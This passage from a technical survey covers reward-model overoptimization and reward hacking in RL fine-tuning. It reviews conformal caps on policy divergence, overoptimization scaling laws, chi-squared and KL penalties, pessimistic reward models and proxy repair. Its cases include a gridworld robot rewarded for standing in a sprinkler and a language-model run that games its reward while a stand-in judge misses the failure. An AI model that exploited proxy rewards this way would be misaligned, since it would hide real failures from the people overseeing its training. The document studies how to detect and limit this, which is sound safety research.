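With a tolerance of 4%, the search stops at M = 2. If there were only a hundred records, including the imaginary one, the imaginary record would carry more weight. The calibrated risk at M = 2 would then be 5.6%, so the search would stop at M = 1.

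The actual likelihood ratios exceed M because the restricted probabilities are scaled up to sum to 1. The largest ratio can be as high as M divided by the share of draws accepted. The difference is small here but can be large. If a trained policy follows a 0.01-quantilizer 99% of the time and the reference otherwise, setting M = 2 still leaves a largest actual ratio of 67. The calibration accounts for this because it uses the scaled probabilities, but a developer who also wants the quantilizer's worst-case guarantee must check the actual ratio.

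The search goes upward from the reference because risk may not always rise with M. Earlier conformal methods, which set a threshold from data to control an average error, required the loss to only rise or only fall as the threshold increased. Prinster and colleagues drop that requirement and instead accept a cap only if every smaller cap in the search also passed. This can be overcautious, since a cap above the first failure might have been safe.

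Their theorem limits the restricted policy's expected loss to

tolerance + max(tolerance, B − tolerance) · ε

where ε is the average relative change in the chosen cap when one record is replaced by another. With a tolerance of 0.2, a maximum loss of 1 and an ε of 0.05, the limit is 0.24. The same records both choose the cap and support the guarantee, so there is no need to set most of them aside for a final test.

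### Three experiments with conformal calibration

The first experiment, on medical question answering, tested the calibration method without changing a policy. GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered the questions, and GPT-4o had split the answers into separate claims. The method removed claims below a confidence threshold and had to keep the share of false claims among the rest at or below a target. Raising the threshold can increase that share, because it can remove true claims and leave a false one. Over 25 random splits of the data, the average share of false claims stayed at or below every target. The method also kept at least as many true claims as two existing methods, and often many more.

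In the second, a model chose which examples to learn from in three datasets, on robot-arm movement, aircraft-wing noise and healthcare use. It was more likely to pick examples for which its predictions were uncertain, and these tended to violate an artificial constraint that Prinster and colleagues added. With a tolerance of 0.2, the method kept the violation rate near the target while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases the error ended lower than it did without the restriction.

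The third experiment is closest to language-model fine-tuning. A transformer with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 tokens, with a vocabulary of 32, to maximize a synthetic function that imitates protein design. Each infeasible sequence counted as a loss of 1. After each round, the researchers fine-tuned the model on the results with DPO. Without a cap, more than 80% of its proposals soon became infeasible. The caps kept the infeasible share near the chosen tolerance while the scores still improved. Tolerances above 0.6 gave slightly better results than no cap, probably because the model wasted fewer trials.

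A tolerance of 0.6 makes sense when a failure wastes one evaluation. None of the experiments involved holding a dangerous behaviour to a rate of one in a thousand, and 32 tokens is very short. For long replies, the records would support only a much smaller departure from the reference at each token.

### What the guarantee covers

The theorem limits the average loss over both prompts and possible sets of records. A policy with an average loss of 5% could fail on every prompt of one rare kind. An unlucky set of records could also lead to a cap that is too high. If one set in ten produced a policy with a loss of 32% and the others produced policies with a loss of 2%, the average would still be 5%. Thomas and colleagues' bound is stricter in this respect, because it limits the chance of approving a bad policy.

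The environment must also stay the same. If users start asking different questions, the old losses no longer represent the new ones, so Prinster and colleagues advise recalibrating. The guarantee covers only the recorded loss, so an unlabelled harm can grow as far as the actual likelihood ratio allows.

The guarantee also requires exact weights. After several rounds, computing them exactly means summing over every ordering of the data, which is too slow. The experiments instead treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples. If the samples miss the output with the largest weight, the calibrated risk is too low. Errors in the log-probabilities, like those that left a clone with 26% of its effective sample size, would also affect the weights.

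Very small tolerances require a lot of data, because the imaginary record always counts as a failure and has a weight of at least 1. If the loss ranges from 0 to 1, a tolerance of one in 10,000 requires about 10,000 records even if none of them contains a failure, and about 160,000 if the largest actual ratio is 16.

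## Experiments that train policies away from the reference and measure true reward

Several research groups have trained policies well beyond the divergences that the guarantees cover and tracked true reward during training, usually using a larger reward model as a substitute. In most of these experiments, true reward first rises and then falls, but the divergence at which it peaks depends on the training method and the proxy reward.

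### Overoptimization curves

Most later experiments follow the design of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of replies instead. The researchers used 90% of these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized GPT-3 policies against each proxy and scored the policies' replies with the gold model.

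Let d be the square root of the KL divergence. These formulas fit the gain in gold score over the reference:

best-of-n: gain = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, which is four times the KL of the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (5.9 nats), then tested it successfully up to n = 60,000 (10 nats).

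The reinforcement-learning formula can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. For a reward with normal tails, the sub-Gaussian bound limits the gain to about 1.4d standard deviations, so the slope there must be finite. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but the alternatives they tried fit worse.

Policies trained against larger proxies reached a higher peak true reward, and b fell smoothly as proxy size grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than guessing. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less true reward than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL.

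Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy can't explain the decline in true reward, since they only slow the gain. Gao and colleagues mainly blame replies unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better in that data, but not at the lengths an optimized policy produces.

A developer can respond by labelling the trained policy's own replies and fitting a new proxy. If d adds up across rounds and the constants stay the same, the reinforcement-learning formula implies that k rounds multiply the peak gain by k. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect it to fail once each round covers too short a distance.

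### Why one KL limit does not fit every method

Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. Best-of-n only selects among the reference's own replies, so its KL grows roughly as ln n. Each reinforcement learning update starts from the previous policy, and KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score instead of KL, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

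A KL limit that works for one method may therefore be far too strict or too loose for another.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold score at any given KL. The penalty raised the proxy score and made the gold score level off earlier, much as stopping training early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) and related methods also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting for reply length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

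### How much divergence the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues saw that more preference data raised the peak, but they found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model in which every possible reply has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons,

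J − J₀ ≤ σ√(2 · min{KL, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all replies that could answer a given prompt.

The KL part is the same sub-Gaussian ceiling as before. For the data part, M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM could answer a new prompt. The data contain no information about any other reply, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of those 2pM. The expected maximum of that many normal rewards is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

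Each tenfold increase in comparisons therefore supports about 2.3 more nats of useful divergence, the same rate as for reweighting old records. With 300,000 comparisons, the data term is 13.3 nats if p is 1 and 6.4 nats if p is 0.001. Nobody knows p for real prompts, so the formula shows how a KL budget should grow with the data but not how large it should be.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 replies each, which gives a divergence of up to about 8 nats by the usual formula. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

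Plain ln M fit almost as well, at 99.0%. Statistical tests favoured the square root for the two larger proxies but did not clearly favour either formula for the smallest. When the researchers added noise that changed a third of the labels, ln M fit the smallest proxy slightly better.

The theory explains why gains level off but not why they reverse. Its proofs assume the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the data, so optimizing it harder never lowers expected true reward, but real proxies make confident mistakes. The experiment also didn't train any policies. It selected or reweighted replies generated by the reference, so it could not produce behaviour missing from those samples.

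### Five environments with known true rewards

The proofs in the fourth section support penalizing the chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with others in five environments: the traffic and glucose simulators, a pandemic simulator whose proxy reward omits the political damage from lockdowns, a small gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes, and language-model fine-tuning. In the gridworld, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler, from which every tomato looks watered.

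The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, using the best coefficient for each penalty. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
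| KL over actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared over actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL over state-action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared over state-action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Without a penalty, the policy did much worse than the reference in every environment. In glucose control, penalties over actions did not improve on the reference either. A chi-squared penalty over occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the reference and a policy trained on the true reward. A KL penalty over occupancy did almost as well, so nearly all of the improvement came from measuring divergence over occupancy instead of actions.

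Switching from KL to chi-squared mattered most in the gridworld, where it raised true reward from 6.86 to 9.17. The policy trained on the true reward scored lower than that, so the last row is not a strict upper limit. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty over states alone gave the best result, −10.24. This closed only about a fifth of the gap, perhaps because the best lockdown policies differ greatly from the reference.

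The chi-squared penalty in the four simulators was an approximation because it used estimated likelihood ratios. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues clipped the penalty on each action and dropped the top and bottom 1% of values when estimating the divergence. Chi-squared depends heavily on the largest values, so the penalty they tested differs most from the theorem's for the rarest behaviour.

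For language models, the two penalties gave nearly the same result. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward model 70 million, and the model standing in for true reward 8 billion. Chi-squared scored 16.94 and KL 16.81, with standard deviations of 0.07 and 0.27 across five runs. The difference of 0.13 is about half the standard deviation of the KL runs, so the results are weak evidence that chi-squared typically scores higher and better evidence that it is more consistent.

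### Choosing the coefficient without seeing true reward

Laidlaw and colleagues used true reward to choose each coefficient, which a developer usually can't do. Their full language-model results show how much the choice matters. The reference policy scored 16.37.

| Coefficient | Chi-squared | KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00008 | 9.20 | 8.80 |
| 0.00025 | 14.05 | 9.48 |
| 0.0008 | 16.94 | 8.84 |
| 0.0025 | 16.84 | 14.22 |
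| 0.008 | 16.71 | 12.73 |
| 0.025 | 16.59 | 16.81 |
| 0.08 | 16.43 | 16.52 |
| 0.25 | 16.22 | 16.33 |
| 0.8 | 16.13 | 16.25 |

Policies trained with the chi-squared penalty beat the reference at five of the nine coefficients, spanning a hundredfold range, while those trained with the KL penalty did so at only two. For both penalties, a coefficient one step from the best produced a policy much worse than the reference. With chi-squared, a coefficient ten times larger than the best lowered true reward by 0.23 points, while one ten times smaller lowered it by 7.74. A developer who is unsure should therefore choose a stronger penalty than the one that looks best.

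The coefficient that Theorem 5.1 recommends never exceeds the proxy's standard deviation, which was 0.05 in glucose control. At 0.05, an exact maximizer would do no worse than the reference. But training at that coefficient with chi-squared over state-action occupancy gave a true reward of −113.3, below the reference's −72.6, while a coefficient of 0.01 gave −47.5. The shortfall at 0.05 was probably caused by errors in the estimated ratios or incomplete optimization, neither of which the theorem's guarantee covers.

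Another option is to train several policies and buy a small number of reliable labels for each. These labels measure true reward directly, so choosing among the policies no longer depends on a divergence bound. The chosen policy then needs a second test on new labels, as do candidates chosen using old records.

### Chi-squared preference optimization against DPO

Huang and colleagues tested chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) by training a model of about a billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, a standard task. GPT-4o compared the model's summaries with those from a baseline. The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries, averaged over three runs. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

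| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The first row is the usual setting for DPO, where the difference is not statistically significant. χPO's advantage appears when training runs too long or the penalty is too weak. With β at 0.005, DPO's summaries almost never won, while χPO's still won about half the time. χPO also declined after four epochs at β = 0.05, so it reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it.

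At equal β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference in KL, so part of its advantage may come from its stronger penalty. With the best setting for each method, the gap is only 0.7 points. χPO is still the safer choice for a developer who can't measure true reward well enough to find the best setting.

### Good summaries at 114 nats

Instead of penalizing distance, a developer can try to make the proxy harder to exploit. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a method called PET. It starts from an ordinary reward model and repeats these steps:

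1. For each prompt, sample 64 replies and take the one the reward model scores highest.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that reply's score relative to the reference's reply, while still fitting the human preference data.

If the data support a high score, lowering it makes the model fit the preferences worse, so the score tends to stay high. Other high scores fall. The researchers then trained a policy on the adjusted model with reinforcement learning. A separate language model judged how often the policy's summaries beat human-written ones:

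| Reward model | KL penalty | KL from reference, in nats | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 9.2 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary | No | 192.6 | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 11.6 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic | No | 114.0 | 40.8% |

The reference won 25.6% of the time. Training without a penalty produced a good policy with the pessimistic reward model but a bad one with the ordinary reward model. The pessimistic model's policy beat ordinary training with a penalty by only 0.6 points, which could easily be noise. On a second task, continuing film reviews with positive sentiment, PET scored 98.3% without a penalty, while ordinary training with one scored 91.8%. The same model judged sentiment and generated the preference labels, so its scores were the true reward by definition.

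A good policy at 114 nats from the reference is consistent with the earlier bounds, which at that distance allow both good and useless policies. Moving far from the reference makes harm possible, but the proxy's errors determine whether training moves towards harm.

Low divergence doesn't show that a policy is good, either. The Mixtral teacher in the fifth section, trained with a divergence budget of 20 nats, learned to say nothing.

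PET's theorem doesn't guarantee the result at 114 nats, because it covers policies that use best-of-n sampling and compares them only with policies that the preference data cover. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL of at most about 3.2 nats, so reinforcement learning took the policy far beyond the region in which PET had searched for errors. Xu and colleagues had to judge the policy's new summaries to learn that it was good. By the exp(KL) rule, reweighting old summaries would have taken about 10⁴⁹ records.

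Other parts of training can still restrain a policy when the penalty is left out. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, but PPO's limit on each update made KL from the starting point grow much more slowly. The 2026 agent-training recipes that Lambert describes also drop the penalty toward the reference, and the experiments in this section suggest that the safety of dropping it depends mainly on how hard the reward is to exploit.

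### Repairing the proxy with new comparisons

A penalty for diverging from the reference helps less when the reference is poor. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, studied this case in the same four simulators, with reference policies such as a gridworld robot that waters only some of the tomatoes. They trained a policy on the proxy, collected preferences between its episodes and the reference's, and used those preferences to learn a correction to the proxy. Then they trained again on the corrected proxy. The correction mostly lowered rewards that were too high.

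The resulting policies beat the reference in all four environments. They also beat policies trained on the original proxy with the best of Laidlaw and colleagues' divergence penalties. The method worked even with a randomly initialized reference, because the reference is used only for comparison, to reveal the proxy's errors.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove, without using a divergence, that the policy is at least as good as the reference once another round of training leaves it unchanged. The proof assumes error-free preferences and a comparison between every possible pair of episodes from the two policies, which no real developer could collect.

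Each result averages three runs. The preferences were generated from the simulator's true reward, with some random noise, whereas real people might miss the harm in a long episode of traffic or insulin dosing. In glucose control, training for longer on the repaired proxy eventually reduced true reward, so the repair left some errors that optimization could exploit.

### When the stand-in for true reward is wrong

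In the language-model experiments, the "true" reward usually comes from another model. Laidlaw and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini compare their fine-tuned models' replies with the reference's. The five chi-squared runs won between 52.0% and 54.0% of comparisons. The KL runs had a similar median, 51.5%, but one won only 11.9%, which Laidlaw and colleagues describe as reward hacking.

The 8-billion-parameter reward model's scores seem to reflect little of that failure. Its scores for the five KL runs had a standard deviation of 0.27, so no two of them can differ by more than 0.85. If both sets of figures describe the same runs, the failed policy scored within 0.85 points of the best one, while policies trained with no penalty scored more than 7 points lower. A researcher who relied on the reward model alone would have concluded that the five policies performed fairly similarly.

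Gold and proxy models can also share mistakes, especially when they have similar designs or training data. If both overrate confident fabrications, a policy that fabricates more will appear to improve on both. Gao and colleagues mention correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer. They also note that their design leaves out the gap between what labellers choose and what people want.

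Averages hide rare failures even when the judge is perfect. A disaster in one reply out of 1,000 lowers a win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the standard errors in Huang and colleagues' comparison (0.2 to 3.9 points). Aouad and colleagues' data could support a better test. They scored about a million reference replies, which would include around 100 examples of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 replies. Researchers could count how often best-of-n picks those replies as n grows, but the published results are average gains.
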